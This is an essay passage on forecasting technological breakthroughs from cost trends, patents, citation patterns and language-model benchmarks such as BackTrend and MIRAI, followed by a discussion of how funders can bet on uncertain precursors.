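| Transistors | −39% |
| Solar modules | −10% |
| Wind turbines (Denmark) | −4% |
| Milk (US) | −2% |

The technologies that improved fastest were also the most erratic, so the ones an observer would most like to forecast are the hardest.

A more serious weakness of the tests is how the technologies were chosen. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13, including crude oil and nuclear power, because their costs had not clearly fallen over the whole record. A forecaster in the past could not have known which to drop. Both groups also needed years of cost data, which exist only for products that somebody kept making. Their results are good evidence that the cost of an established product is fairly predictable, but much weaker evidence about a laboratory prototype.

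### Solar power

A solar module that could produce one watt cost $256 in 1956, or about $1,910 in 2013 dollars. By 2013 the price was 82 cents. Farmer and Lafond contrast this with coal, which cost about the same as in 1890 after inflation, and with American nuclear power, which had become two or three times more expensive.

For years, official projections did not reflect what this trend implied. Through the 2000s and much of the 2010s, the main scenarios in the annual outlook from the International Energy Agency, which advises governments on energy, repeatedly showed the amount of solar power installed each year levelling off. Annual installations kept growing, so each new edition showed them levelling off from a higher starting point. The agency has defended these as scenarios showing what would happen under existing or announced policies, not forecasts. That distinction is fair, but many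 readers used the scenarios as forecasts, and the agency could have corrected an error that kept going in the same direction.

Official optimism can be just as persistent. Farmer and Lafond note that forecasts of nuclear power's cost in the United States were too low by a factor of about three for several decades. In both cases, extending the cost trend would probably have produced better forecasts.

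Extending the trend still leaves a wide range of possible costs. Using data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues expected electricity from household solar panels to cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a typical error range of 3 to 12 cents. For 2030, they expected 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents.

Farmer and Lafond forecast only the price of the modules. They estimated about a 5% chance that modules would cost more in 2030 than in 2013. Their formula gives a central estimate of 15 cents per watt for 2030, with a 95% range from about 2 cents to $1.20. Chinese factories were already selling modules for around 10 cents per watt by the end of 2024.

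They also showed how to include uncertainty when estimating when one technology will become cheaper than another. Suppose a rival technology cost a third as much as solar modules in 2013 and its cost never changed. Using their figures for solar, the chance that modules would be cheaper than the rival is about 10% in 2018, 50% in 2024 and 72% in 2030. These probabilities would be more useful to an investor than the single date of 2024.

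### Roberts's cost comparison

Packet switching is a rare case in which someone published a calculation of the crossing. A packet network needs more computing than a telephone-style network but less line capacity, so it becomes cheaper once the price of computing falls far enough. A chart by Larry Roberts, who ran the ARPANET project, shows the cost of the computing falling about a thousandfold between 1962 and 1977, or 37% a year, while the cost of communication falls by about 10% a year. In 1962 the computing cost about 14 times as much as the communication. With these figures, the catching-up formula puts the crossing seven years later, in 1969, the year the ARPANET started.

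It would be natural to assume that Roberts made this calculation and then built the network. Kleinrock (1976), in *On Communications and Networks*, could easily give that impression, as he writes that Roberts had shown that a packet network was due to appear in the very late 1960s. But Roberts says he did the analysis in 1974, after it was clear that the technology worked. He thinks it would have been possible in the mid-1960s "if someone were to have asked the right questions". (The chart also casts doubt on his later recollection that packet switching was already four or five times cheaper in 1969, since it shows the advantage only beginning that year.)

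Roberts did the same calculation for telephone calls in 1982. He found that packet switching had become cheaper in 1978, and suggested that the industry might take ten to fifteen years to notice. He expected the whole telephone system to convert by 2000, but telephone companies were still retiring their old switches in the 2020s. His calculation compared the costs of the two methods, but a company that already owned working switches could put off replacing them for decades.

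### Estimating improvement from patents

Cost records are often missing, especially for new technologies. Singh and colleagues tried to estimate improvement rates from patents instead:

1. They sorted about five million US patents, granted between 1976 and 2015, into 1,757 fields.
2. They measured each patent's *centrality*, which is how often it lies on the chains of citations that connect other patents. They adjusted this for the patent's age and subject, so that scores ran from 0 to 1.
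3. They took 30 technologies whose improvement rates were already known and fitted a formula that predicts the rate from the average centrality of the patents.
4. They applied the formula to all 1,757 fields.

Leaving out a correction for the use of logarithms, the formula is:

yearly improvement = e^(6.22X − 4.97)

X is the average centrality. A field where X is 0.5 would improve by about 15% a year, and one where X is 0.6 by about 29%.

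Most fields improved fairly slowly. The average rate was 19% a year, and 83% of fields improved by less than 25%. Only 201 fields, about 11%, beat the 36.5% estimated for computer chips. The 20 fastest all involved software, while the slowest included candles, handles and clothes hangers. The number of patents in a field explained only about 2% of the variation in speed, so a field with many patents doesn't necessarily improve quickly.

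The highest estimates, such as 229% a year for managing computer networks, are hard to check because people have rarely measured software performance over long periods. The method also requires at least 100 patents in a field and three years of citations for each patent, so it cannot be used to assess a technology that has only just appeared. The estimate for routing in packet networks is 114%, but it uses patents granted up to 2015, when the internet's importance was already obvious. The estimate for medicines is only 7–9%, so an analyst who relied on these figures would have had no reason to look closely at mRNA vaccines.

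Fast improvement would also be a fairly weak sign on its own. If every transformative technology improved faster than chips, and 11% of the others did too, the likelihood ratio would be about 9. If 1 precursor in 1,000 becomes transformative, a fast-improving one would still have just under a 1% chance of doing so.

### Choosing what to measure

Roberts compared the cost of computing with the cost of communication lines, so he could calculate when the two trends crossed. A telephone engineer of the 1960s might have tracked the sound quality of long-distance calls instead, and would have learned nothing useful about computer networks.

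Even an obvious measure such as price can mislead. Farmer and Lafond point out that the price of a television set doesn't reflect how much better the sets became. They also note that the other parts of a solar installation have not fallen in price as fast as the modules. This is one reason household solar power in the United States still cost well over 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, despite the cheap modules.

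Choosing which trend to follow is no easier for AI. Scaling laws describe how well a model predicts text, while other trends measure the length of the tasks it can complete.

### Trends that bend

*The real cost of sequencing* describes the long improvement in computer hardware as a series of overlapping S-curves. Each new method improves slowly, then quickly, and then levels off as another takes over. On this view, the trend continues only as long as people keep finding new methods.

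Singh and colleagues are more sceptical of S-curves. They point to cases in which the levelling off affected only one company or didn't last, and to long records that fit a constant rate of improvement with random shocks better than an S-curve. The disagreement matters when a technology stalls. Solar costs rose for several years in the 2000s, and anyone who mistook this for the top of an S-curve would have given up on solar just before prices fell sharply.

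Other trends have sped up and then stopped. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, gives several examples, including the airspeed record. The record rose by an average of 16 miles per hour a year until 1956 and 129 a year afterwards. But nobody has beaten the record for a piloted jet that an American crew set in 1976.

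The highest temperature at which any known material was superconducting rose by 0.41 degrees a year until the discoveries of the late 1980s, and then by 5.7 degrees a year. Someone who extended the new rate from 93 kelvin in 1987 would have expected room-temperature superconductors by about 2022.

### Advances that jump

AI Impacts was mainly looking for sudden jumps, which no trend would have predicted. It measured the size of each jump by how many years early the progress came, compared with the previous rate. If a measure had been rising by 2 units a year and then gained 200 units in five years, it made 100 years of progress in five, a jump of 95 years. AI Impacts called a jump "substantial" if it was worth at least ten years, "large" if it was worth at least 100, and "robust" if the earlier trend was clear enough to establish that something unusual had happened.

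The group examined 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology:

| Size of jump | Jumps found | Trends with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Substantial (at least 10 years) | 88 | 20 |
| Large (at least 100 years) | 39 | 15 |
| Large and robust | 14 | 12 |

Ten events produced the 14 large and robust jumps, because one event can affect several measures. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes these events as contributing more progress than another century of the old trend would have. Nuclear weapons, for example, increased the energy released per kilogram of explosive by about 7,000 years' worth of earlier progress.

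Twelve of the 38 trends (32%) contained jumps, but that share can't be applied to all technologies because AI Impacts deliberately picked trends that seemed likely to contain them. It says its figures are at best a rough upper limit.

Nuño Sempere, a forecasting researcher, tried to get a fairer sample in *a prior for technological discontinuities*. He took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology and judged that 19 had shown a jump, 13 might have, and 18 probably had not. He called 12 of the jumps "big" (24% of the 50 technologies). He guessed that about a third of these 12 would meet AI Impacts' standard for a large and robust jump, or 4 of the 50 (8%).

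These figures depend heavily on Sempere's judgement, since he mostly read each technology's Wikipedia article instead of collecting data. Of the eight technologies in the 50 that AI Impacts had already studied, Sempere marked seven as plausible big jumps, but AI Impacts had found jumps in only three. Wikipedia's editors also tend to list technologies that mattered, so the sample is little help in understanding precursors that came to nothing.

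One reader objected that the distinction was nearly useless. The reader argued that almost anything can look continuous with enough hindsight and enough measures to choose from, and that it hardly matters if a few specialists watched a number rise when everyone else was surprised.

AlexNet supports this objection. Its gain in the 2012 ImageNet contest was worth about four years of progress at the earlier rate, below the ten-year threshold, so AI Impacts doesn't count it as a jump. AI Impacts does count the superconductor that worked at 93 kelvin as a 140-year jump, although AlexNet has had far more influence.

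## Can papers and patents flag a breakthrough early?

Cost and performance trends take years to measure, so they are little use for judging a new laboratory result. But scientists usually publish such results, and companies often patent them. Databases hold tens of millions of papers and patents and the citations between them. If breakthroughs leave a recognizable pattern in these records, a computer could search for it.

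The most obvious sign of a breakthrough is a run of citations from other papers, but some papers that later became very influential went almost uncited for decades.

### Sleeping beauties

Researchers who study publication statistics call a paper a *sleeping beauty* if it attracts little notice for years and then suddenly becomes popular. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, devised a score for this, the *beauty coefficient*:

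B = sum, from t = 0 to t = m, of (ℓ_t − c_t) / max(1, c_t)

ℓ_t = c_0 + (c_m − c_0) × t/m

Here c_t is the number of citations a paper receives t years after publication, and m is the year in which its citations peak. ℓ_t is the number it would have received in year t if its citations had risen in a straight line from publication to the peak. For each year, the formula divides the shortfall below that line by the citations the paper received that year (or by 1 if there were none). A paper that receives few citations for a long time and then reaches a high peak has a large B, while one whose citations climb steadily or peak at once scores about zero.

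Van Raan and Winnink (2019), in *Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research*, give an example of a citation history that works well here. The paper peaks in year 9 with 15 citations:

| Year | Citations | Straight line | Added to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.7 | 1.67 |
| 2 | 0 | 3.3 | 3.33 |
| 3 | 0 | 5.0 | 5.00 |
| 4 | 1 | 6.7 | 5.67 |
| 5 | 1 | 8.3 | 7.33 |
| 6 | 5 | 10.0 | 1.00 |
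| 7 | 9 | 11.7 | 0.30 |
| 8 | 10 | 13.3 | 0.33 |
| 9 | 15 | 15.0 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 24.6, nearly all of it from the first five years. Ke and colleagues date a paper's awakening to the year when its citations are furthest below the line. Here that is year 5, just before citations rose sharply.

They calculated B for 22 million papers from more than a century of science. The scores ranged from around zero to 11,600, with no gap between sleeping beauties and ordinary papers. The example above would fall just outside the top 1%. The highest score belonged to a 1906 paper on how dissolved substances stick to surfaces, which woke in 2002. A 1958 recipe for making graphite oxide came second. It woke in 2007, three years after physicists reported isolating graphene, which chemists can make from graphite oxide. A famous 1935 paper on quantum mechanics by Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen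 woke in 1994.

The delayed attention came mostly from other fields. For about 80% of the 1,000 highest-scoring papers, at least three-quarters of the citations came from outside the paper's own discipline.

A late burst of citations doesn't always mean that people had overlooked a breakthrough. In 1977 Wayne Zachary published a study of friendships in a karate club that split in two. About thirty years later it became one of the top sleeping beauties in the social sciences, because network researchers had adopted its data as a standard test for software that finds groups.

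### What early citations miss

Ke and colleagues conclude that sleeping beauties are not exceptional, but earlier researchers had called them rare. Both descriptions are reasonable, because no natural boundary separates sleeping beauties from other papers and their number depends on the chosen cutoff.

Van Raan and Winnink looked at medical papers that averaged no more than one citation a year for their first five years. Over the next five years, 5,247 of these papers, or about 1 in 800, rose above five citations a year, while about 4.3 million stayed below. Such rises are much rarer under a stricter definition. *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (2015) counted 989,205 physics papers with no citations at all in their first five years. Only 52 of them, about 1 in 19,000, averaged at least five a year over the next two.

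Anyone who ignores papers with hardly any citations after five years will almost always be right. But a method based on early citations mostly finds work that other researchers have already noticed, so it is of limited help to someone trying to notice it first. It also undervalues the most novel papers, which tend to collect citations late.

Patents sometimes cite a paper before scientists do. Van Raan and Winnink found 663 medical sleeping beauties that patents eventually cited. In 313 cases, the first patent citation came within five years of publication, while scientists were still largely overlooking the paper. The share of patent-cited sleeping beauties cited this early rose from about a quarter for papers from the 1980s to 70–80% for those published after 2000. But patents never cited 87% of all the sleeping beauties. Judging how useful an early patent citation is as a sign would also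 require knowing how often patents cite papers that scientists continue to overlook.

### Counting words

Another approach is to follow ideas rather than papers, by counting the words that describe them. Ebadi and colleagues, who treat rare but fast-growing terms as weak signals, tried this on research into hypersonic flight (faster than five times the speed of sound). They collected the titles and abstracts of 21,590 papers from 1985 to 2020, divided them into 12 three-year intervals, and used a language model to pick 500 keywords from each. After removing duplicates and common words, they had 4,366 terms. They then calculated each term's visibility in each interval:

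visibility = (uses of the term / papers in the interval) × [1 − 0.05 × (12 − j)]

The interval number, j, runs from 1 to 12. The second part of the formula gives recent uses more weight, rising from 0.45 in the first interval to 1 in the last. Finally, they placed every term on a *keyword emergence map* according to how common it was and how fast its visibility was growing, and divided the map at the median of each:

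| | Slower growth | Faster growth |
|---|---|---|
| **Rare** | Latent signal | Weak signal |
| **Common** | Well known | Strong signal |

A single paper that repeats a phrase forty times could distort this map, so Ebadi and colleagues made a second map that counts the papers containing each term. They kept only the terms that fell in the same quarter of both maps. Hypersonics specialists then checked the resulting 442 signals and sorted them into categories.

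Single terms are unreliable because one idea can go by several names. In *WISDOM*, a later version, Ebadi, Auger and Gauthier (2024) grouped 9,046 papers on underwater sensing into 73 topics and looked for weak signals among the topics instead of single terms.

These maps shorten the list an expert has to read, but they don't estimate how likely each item is to matter. Because the boundaries are medians, about half the terms count as fast-growing even in a field where little is happening. Someone also has to choose the field first, and an analyst searching the vaccine literature in 2005 could easily have missed a paper about how immune cells recognize RNA.

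### Measures that need the future

Bryan Kelly and three other economists published a method for finding important patents in 2021. They compared the text of US patents going back to 1840, giving more weight to words that had been rare in earlier patents. Their assumption was that an important patent looks unlike what came before and like what came after, so they calculated:

importance = similarity to patents of the next ten years / similarity to patents of the previous five years

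The result is a score for every patent, including nineteenth-century ones that cite nothing. This is very useful for historians, but nobody can calculate the numerator until ten years later. The denominator is available immediately, but a patent for a useless invention may also look unlike anything before it.

The *disruption index*, or CD index, applies a similar idea to citations. It uses the papers published in the years after the one being judged, usually five:

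D = (F − J) / (F + J + R)

F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, J is the number that cite both, and R is the number that cite only its references. If 60 papers cite the paper without its references, 20 cite both, and 20 cite only the references, D is 0.4. A score near 1 means that later papers cite the paper instead of its references, and a score near −1 means that they cite them together.

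In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in *Nature* that average disruptiveness had fallen for decades across 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. In *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024), Holst, Algaba and colleagues blame faulty records. If a database lists no references for a paper, no later work can be counted as citing them, so a single citation to the paper gives it the maximum score of 1. A software bug had hidden 972,161 papers with this score from one of the original charts. When Holst and colleagues left them out, the decline almost disappeared for papers and shrank substantially for patents. They also checked 100 papers listed without references in a similar database and found that 93 did have some.

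Park, Leahey and Funk reply in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025) that the decline remains significant even in a statistical model Holst and colleagues designed to correct for the problem. They also criticize the similar database, which includes editorials, obituaries and *The Cat in the Hat Comes Back*. Of the 100 papers, 48 were also in the database Park and colleagues had used, and 45 of those had their references properly recorded there. Both sides' figures show some decline for patents, but the argument about papers isn't settled.

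The index would be a poor early warning whichever side is right. Park and colleagues report an average score of 0.131 for papers that won Nobel prizes and 0.040 for all papers, so the index carries some information. But 972,161 papers, about 4% of the total, got the maximum score, which is far above the Nobel average.

### Early-warning systems

The US intelligence services' research agency, IARPA, began a programme called FUSE (Foresight and Understanding from Scientific Exposition) in 2011. It paid several teams to build software that would scan huge numbers of papers and patents, in more than one language, and flag emerging technical fields for analysts to examine, with the evidence for each.

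One team, led by Kathleen McKeown at Columbia University, tried to predict which technical terms would become prominent. It used the full text of 3.8 million articles and basic records, such as authors and citations, for 48 million articles. The full text was more useful than the basic records, though the two together worked best. This suggests how scientists write about an idea contains information that citation counts leave out. FUSE's teams published their methods, but there seems to be no public tally of the programme's correct predictions and false alarms. A term can also become prominent in journals without the technology ever leaving the laboratory.

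James Weis and Joseph Jacobson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published a better-known system, DELPHI, in 2021. They used data from 42 biotechnology journals to build a network of papers, authors and journals, then trained a model on how each paper's position in the network changed over time. MIT News quotes a description of this approach as "tracking the early spread of ideas". The model used 29 indicators, mostly about citations and the authors' connections, to predict whether a paper would be among the top 5% by a measure of influence that gives extra weight to citations from influential papers.

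In a test on past data, DELPHI identified 19 of 20 seminal biotechnologies from 1980 to 2014. The test started from known successes, so this figure doesn't include false alarms. Horizons' *Algorithms predict the success of publications* describes the result as correctly predicting, in 19 out of 20 cases, whether a publication would reach the top 5%, which would be a much stronger result. Times Higher Education's *Artificial intelligence tool predicts ‘seminal’ research* (2021) reports that the system analysed almost 1.7 million papers, so a list of the top 5% would contain about 85,000. Seminal papers are so rare that most of that list would be false alarms, even if it included every one of them.

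Horizons reports that several researchers objected to the whole idea. Anders Sandberg of Oxford University cited the rule that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Daniel Koch of King's College London said that a system built on citations optimizes "scientific self-reference". Others worried that it would carry existing biases about gender and background into funding decisions. These objections mainly concern using DELPHI to allocate funding, and they apply less to an analyst who just wants a reading list.

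Weis and Jacobson also named 50 papers from 2018 that they expected to reach the top 5%. Those papers are now eight years old, so anyone with a citation database can check whether they did.

### BackTrend: looking for signals in AI research

Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *BackTrend*, built a test of whether AI systems can pick out early signals that were later borne out. They started with 25 AI topics that a 2024 report from the European Commission's research centre had listed, such as large language models and machine unlearning (making a trained model forget particular data). They treated these topics as mature and worked backwards:

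1. They collected about 278,000 papers on the topics from 2019 to 2024.
2. A language model read the abstracts from 2019 to 2023 and listed the research problems and methods they mentioned. After merging near-duplicates, this gave 133,426 candidates.
3. For each candidate, they calculated the share of the topic's papers that dealt with it each year.
4. They kept the candidates that passed four tests of how this share had changed.
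5. Two of the researchers checked the 125 survivors and accepted 66 as genuine early signals.

The four tests were:

- **Growth:** an exponential curve fitted to the share, from some starting year up to 2023, had to rise.
- **Confirmation:** the share in 2024 had to be at least 1.2 times its highest value from 2019 to 2023.
- **Persistence:** for a problem, the share in 2023 had to be at least 80% of its peak since the starting year. For a method, it could not fall by more than 20% from one year to the next, except after a year with no more than one paper.
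- **Faint beginnings:** before the starting year, the share could not have exceeded its value in that year or 60% of its 2023 value, whichever was higher.

One method that passed was letting a language model look up documents before answering. With 2023 set at 1, its share of papers on language models was 0.03 in 2019, 0.17 in 2020, 0.25 in 2021, 0.45 in 2022 and 2.95 in 2024.

The 2024 figures are not quite comparable with the others. Through 2023, a paper counted if its abstract matched the candidate, but in 2024 it counted if it cited any of the candidate's early papers. Zhou and colleagues sensibly made this change because ideas often get new names as they mature, but some of the apparent jumps in 2024 may come from the new method.

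The 66 signals fall in 18 of the 25 topics. In several of the other seven, nothing that started out obscure rose enough in 2024 to pass the confirmation test. Some mature topics may not have had a faint early signal of this kind.

Zhou and colleagues then gave seven AI systems the name of each topic and asked for at least ten early signals, using only evidence from before the end of 2023. A guess counted only if it meant the same specific research topic as one of the 66 signals. They scored the answers with *F1*, which combines *precision* (P, the share of guesses that are right) with *recall* (R, the share of true signals found):

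F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose there are two true signals and a system makes ten guesses, one of which is right. Its precision (P) is 10%, its recall (R) is 50% and its F1 is 17%. F1 is low whenever P or R is low, so a system can't score well by guessing wildly or by making one safe guess.

| System | F1 | Signals found in first ten guesses |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 10.1% | 18.5% |
| Qwen3-30B with retrieved papers | 6.6% | 9.8% |
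| DR-Tulu-8B (research agent) | 6.0% | 14.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7% | 14.4% |
| Tongyi-DR-30B-A3B (research agent) | 5.6% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 5.3% | 8.4% |
| Qwen3-8B with retrieved papers | 4.4% | 12.7% |

The F1 scores make the systems look worse than they were, because the benchmark grades problems and methods separately for each topic, and a typical list has only two or three true signals. A system that made ten guesses and matched both signals on a list of two would have a precision of 20% and an F1 of 33%. In the last column, which is easier to interpret, even the best system missed more than four-fifths of the signals. The systems were also told which topics would mature, which no real forecaster would know.

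Many of the guesses counted as wrong may have been right. Two annotators examined 100 of the 589 unmatched guesses without seeing the official list. One judged 57% of them defensible early signals, and the other 49%. BackTrend's list could therefore be very incomplete, but the annotators only had to find a guess plausible, while the official signals had to pass the four tests. The annotators also already knew how AI research had developed after 2023.

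Memory, by contrast, could make the scores too high. Zhou and colleagues could block later papers from search results, but they could only ask a language model to disregard what it had learned about 2024 in training. DeepSeek-R1, which had the best scores, worked from memory. The real ability to forecast may therefore be even lower than the scores suggest.

The test did not include any of the strongest models of late 2026. They might do much better, but their training data also contains more about what happened in 2024, so a higher score would be harder to interpret.

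Extra searching didn't reliably help. One of the research agents found 18.2% of the signals when limited to eight rounds of searching and 10.4% with no limit. Like the other systems, it often guessed in the right area but was too broad, too narrow or focused on a neighbouring problem.

### Can language models predict what research will achieve?

Other researchers have tested language models on easier tasks, such as predicting citations or choosing the better of two ideas. The results are much stronger evidence of forecasting ability if the outcomes were unknown when the model was trained. *SciImpact* (2026), a set of comparisons between more and less successful research, acknowledges that it is not purely a test of forecasting, because a model's training data may already show which works became famous.

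Li and Jacobson (2026) took more care over dates in *MIRAI*. Jacobson also worked on DELPHI, which needed data from after publication, but MIRAI uses only a paper's title, abstract and date. In one test, the researchers trained it on information up to the end of 2023, had it rank 62,555 papers from early 2024, and compared its ranking with the papers' citations two years later. A perfect ranking would have a correlation of 1 and a random one about 0. MIRAI's was 0.58, while the correlation for GPT-4o, whose training data also ended before 2024, was 0.34. The top 5% of papers in MIRAI's ranking received 37% of all the citations.

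That is a real and fairly good forecast, but it is a forecast of popularity. In a test on 2021 papers, MIRAI's predictions had a correlation of 0.62 with citations over five years, but only 0.47 with a measure that gives more weight to citations from influential papers. Li and Jacobson have also published a list of the 2025 and 2026 papers they expect to have the most impact, which nobody can fully score until the early 2030s.

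In *PreScience*, Ajith, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested forecasts of AI research from October 2024 to September 2025. Some of the language models had training data from that period, but they found that this made little difference. In one task, a model was given the main papers that a future paper would build on and asked to write its title and abstract. GPT-5 averaged 5.6 out of 10 for similarity to the actual title and abstract, compared with 4.3 for reusing one of the earlier papers. In another task, simple statistical methods predicted how each of 202 topics' share of papers would change. The best method explained 17% of the variation, and extending past trends in a straight line explained 15%.

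Predicting experimental results may be more useful than predicting citations, because it could save researchers from running experiments that fail. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues (2025) gave a specially trained version of GPT-4.1 pairs of AI research ideas and asked which would do better on standard tests. The results had all appeared after the underlying model's training data ended. The model chose correctly 77% of the time. It scored 64% on language-processing ideas alone, while human experts scored 49%, no better than guessing. It also got about 64% right on a set of unpublished ideas, which is the cleanest test, but the set was too small to prove much.

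*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that small models with similar training can match or beat much larger ones. Its results come from public leaderboards on a website that has since closed, so recent models' training data may include some of them. Choosing between two ideas is also much easier than finding one good idea among thousands.

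Zhang and Evans (2025), in *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact*, estimated how surprising a paper's content was from how badly language models predicted its wording. They used five models and more than two million papers published after the models were trained. Replacing words with synonyms made little difference to the estimates.

Reviewers disagreed more about the surprising papers. Award-winning papers were more surprising on average, and so were papers funded by DARPA, the defence agency that backed mRNA vaccines early. Papers funded by the National Institutes of Health, which had turned down Karikó and Weissman, were less surprising. But the most surprising papers were over-represented among both the most celebrated and the most heavily discounted work.

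## What can funders and governments do when they cannot tell which precursor will matter?

A funder can't just back the papers that language models score as most surprising, and other selection methods have similar problems. Governments have mostly responded by monitoring emerging technologies more systematically, which helps a little. They can also spend in ways that depend less on picking correctly.

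### Organized watching

Many organizations now publish horizon scans. Fraunhofer ISI's *Scan of scans* gathered 64 technology scans from 2020 to 2025. Wintle, Kennicutt and Sutherland distinguish exploratory scanning, which looks for issues nobody has identified yet, from issue-centred scanning, which looks for more evidence about issues already on a list.

The National Research Council's 2010 design for "persistent forecasting" does both. In outline, it would work like this:

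1. Experts and members of the public, in many countries and languages, suggest possible disruptions.
2. Analysts start from each imagined disruption and work backwards to what would have to happen first.
3. They choose measurements to track, such as price or performance, and *signposts*, events that would suggest the disruption is getting closer. One signpost is an established technology that stops improving.
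4. The system sends an alert when a measurement passes a set threshold, and analysts update the forecast.
5. The operators regularly review which disruptions they missed and why.

The second step is probably the most useful, because it forces analysts to list the missing complements. But nobody seems to have tested the whole design. The National Research Council's task was only to describe such a system. The US defence officials who asked for its advice had already commissioned a system called X2, which had collected 697 signals and 262 forecasts by November 2008. The council found that too few people had contributed to each forecast to produce meaningful probabilities.

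The council also examined Delta Scan, a project of the British government's Horizon Scanning Centre that condensed the views of more than 250 experts into 100 short papers about the next 50 years. The council called the result insightful but "not particularly surprising", since most of the topics were already well understood. One paper predicted that radio tags would be in wide use by 2015, so that people could "google" their lost belongings. Shops and warehouses adopted the tags, but finding lost keys with a phone became common only later, and mostly with a different radio technology. No one seems to have published a score for all 100 papers.

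Japan has checked its lists more thoroughly. About every five years since 1971, it has surveyed experts on hundreds of developments that might happen in the following 30 years. It uses the *Delphi method*, in which the experts answer the same questions at least twice and see a summary of everyone's answers in between. Yokoo (2011), in *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*, reports that about 70% of the topics in the first five surveys had at least partly come true.

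The qualifier "at least partly" matters a lot, because a chart in the Institute for Future Engineering's *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011) suggests that only 28% of the 1971 topics and 10% of the 1992 topics had come true in full roughly 20 years after each survey. The assessors didn't compare the predicted dates with the actual ones. The surveys foresaw worldwide booking systems and searchable electronic libraries, but they also expected an HIV vaccine by 2003 and room-temperature superconductors in industrial products by 2008.

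Yokoo points out that the surveys report the median answer, which can hide a far-sighted minority. In February 1997, scientists announced the birth of Dolly the cloned sheep, who was already seven months old. Just before the announcement, the experts had predicted that cloning livestock from body cells would become possible in 2015.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) relies on software instead. As Eulaerts, Joanny and colleagues (2019), in *Weak signals in Science and Technologies*, explain, it extracted more than four million terms from 2.15 million recent papers and searched for each term in publications since 1996. It then calculated:

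activeness = documents from the last three years / all documents since 1996

A high score means most of the work is new. After the software and staff removed errors and weak candidates, 256 signals remained.

The JRC doesn't seem to have published a tally of how the entries on its earlier lists turned out, but some are easy to judge now. The 2019 list included semaglutide, which became a very successful weight-loss drug, though US regulators had already approved it for diabetes in 2017. It also included generative adversarial networks, then the leading way to make realistic images with AI. It left out language models and mRNA vaccines, and a year later the vaccines mattered more than almost anything on the list.

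Both appear in the 2024 list in *Weak signals in Science and Technologies* (Eulaerts, Grabowska and Bergamini, 2025). By then billions of people had received mRNA vaccines. The list was based on papers only up to June 2023, so some delay was inevitable. The AI topics that Zhou and colleagues treated as mature in BackTrend came from the same list. The JRC's method is good at finding subjects that many researchers have recently taken up. This is useful to a government, but it identifies subjects later than the name "weak signal" implies.

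Most other organizations check their lists even less. The World Economic Forum (2023) looked back at the 100 technologies in its first ten annual lists, but mainly to pick out success stories, such as the "genomic vaccines" it listed in 2017.

### How small a chance is worth acting on?

The National Research Council recommends a low alert threshold for developments that would have a large impact and a high one for those that would have a small impact. The reasoning is the same as for any bet. If p is the chance of success, V is what success would be worth and C is the cost, the bet pays on average when:

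p × V > C, or V / C > 1 / p

The earlier example assumed that 1 precursor in 1,000 becomes transformative, which gave a precursor with one strong sign a 1.6% chance. Funding it makes sense only if success would be worth more than about 63 times the cost. If only 1 precursor in 10,000 succeeds, the same sign leaves a 0.16% chance, and success has to be worth more than about 625 times the cost.

Transformative technologies can easily be worth that much to society, but rarely to the people who paid for them. The economist William Nordhaus estimated that in the second half of the twentieth century, American innovators kept only about 2% of the value of their innovations. An investor who expects to keep 2% needs the technology to be worth more than 3,000 times its cost. This is a strong argument for public funding of long shots, even if officials are no better than investors at spotting them.

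A funder also needs to make many such bets. With 100 independent projects, each with a 1.6% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 80%. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 186 projects.

### Paying to find out first

Funders can often avoid paying the full cost of a long shot by running a small experiment first. Suppose that developing a technology costs $100 million, success would be worth $4 billion, and the chance of success is 1.6%. The expected value is only $64 million, so this is a bad bet. Now suppose that a $1 million experiment would pass 90% of the technologies that would succeed, but only 10% of those that would fail. A technology that passed would have about a 13% chance of success and an expected value of about $510 million, so it would be worth the $100 million to develop.

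| | Develop at once | Test first |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the test | – | $1 million |
| Chance of going on to development | 100% | 11.3% |
| Average development cost | $100 million | $11.3 million |
| Average value of success | $64 million | $57.6 million |
| Average result | $36 million loss | $45.3 million gain |

The test turns a bad bet into a good one, although it wrongly rejects one future success in ten. Economists call this gain *option value*, because the funder buys the right to continue without promising to do so. The option is worth much less if the funder can't bring itself to stop after a bad result.

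The economist Sabrina Howell found good evidence for small early grants when she compared small companies that had narrowly won a US Department of Energy grant with those that had narrowly missed one. A first grant of about $150,000 raised a company's chance of later getting venture capital from about 10% to 19%, apparently because the money let it build and test a prototype. A second grant of about $1 million had no such effect. Attracting venture capital doesn't make a technology transformative, but it does mean that someone else was willing to pay for the next step.

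Howell and several colleagues later studied a US Air Force grant program that had traditionally told companies what to develop but began letting some of them propose anything the Air Force might find useful. Winning one of these open competitions made a company more likely to attract venture capital and later military contracts, while winning a conventional one did not. A funder who can't tell which technology will matter next may therefore do better to let companies propose their own ideas.

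Some technologies have no cheap decisive test. In 1987, a small experiment could show that a ceramic was superconducting, but not whether factories could ever make long wires from it.

### Several bets at once

Operation Warp Speed is the best-known recent case of a government funding several technologies at once. IFP puts its budget at $18 billion. Its main portfolio had two vaccines of each of three types:

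| Type | Vaccine | Result in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| mRNA | Pfizer–BioNTech | Authorized December 2020 |
| mRNA | Moderna | Authorized December 2020 |
| Viral vector | Johnson & Johnson | Authorized February 2021, later restricted |
| Viral vector | Oxford–AstraZeneca | Never authorized |
| Protein | Novavax | Authorized July 2022 |
| Protein | Sanofi–GSK | Delayed by a weak early result, never authorized |

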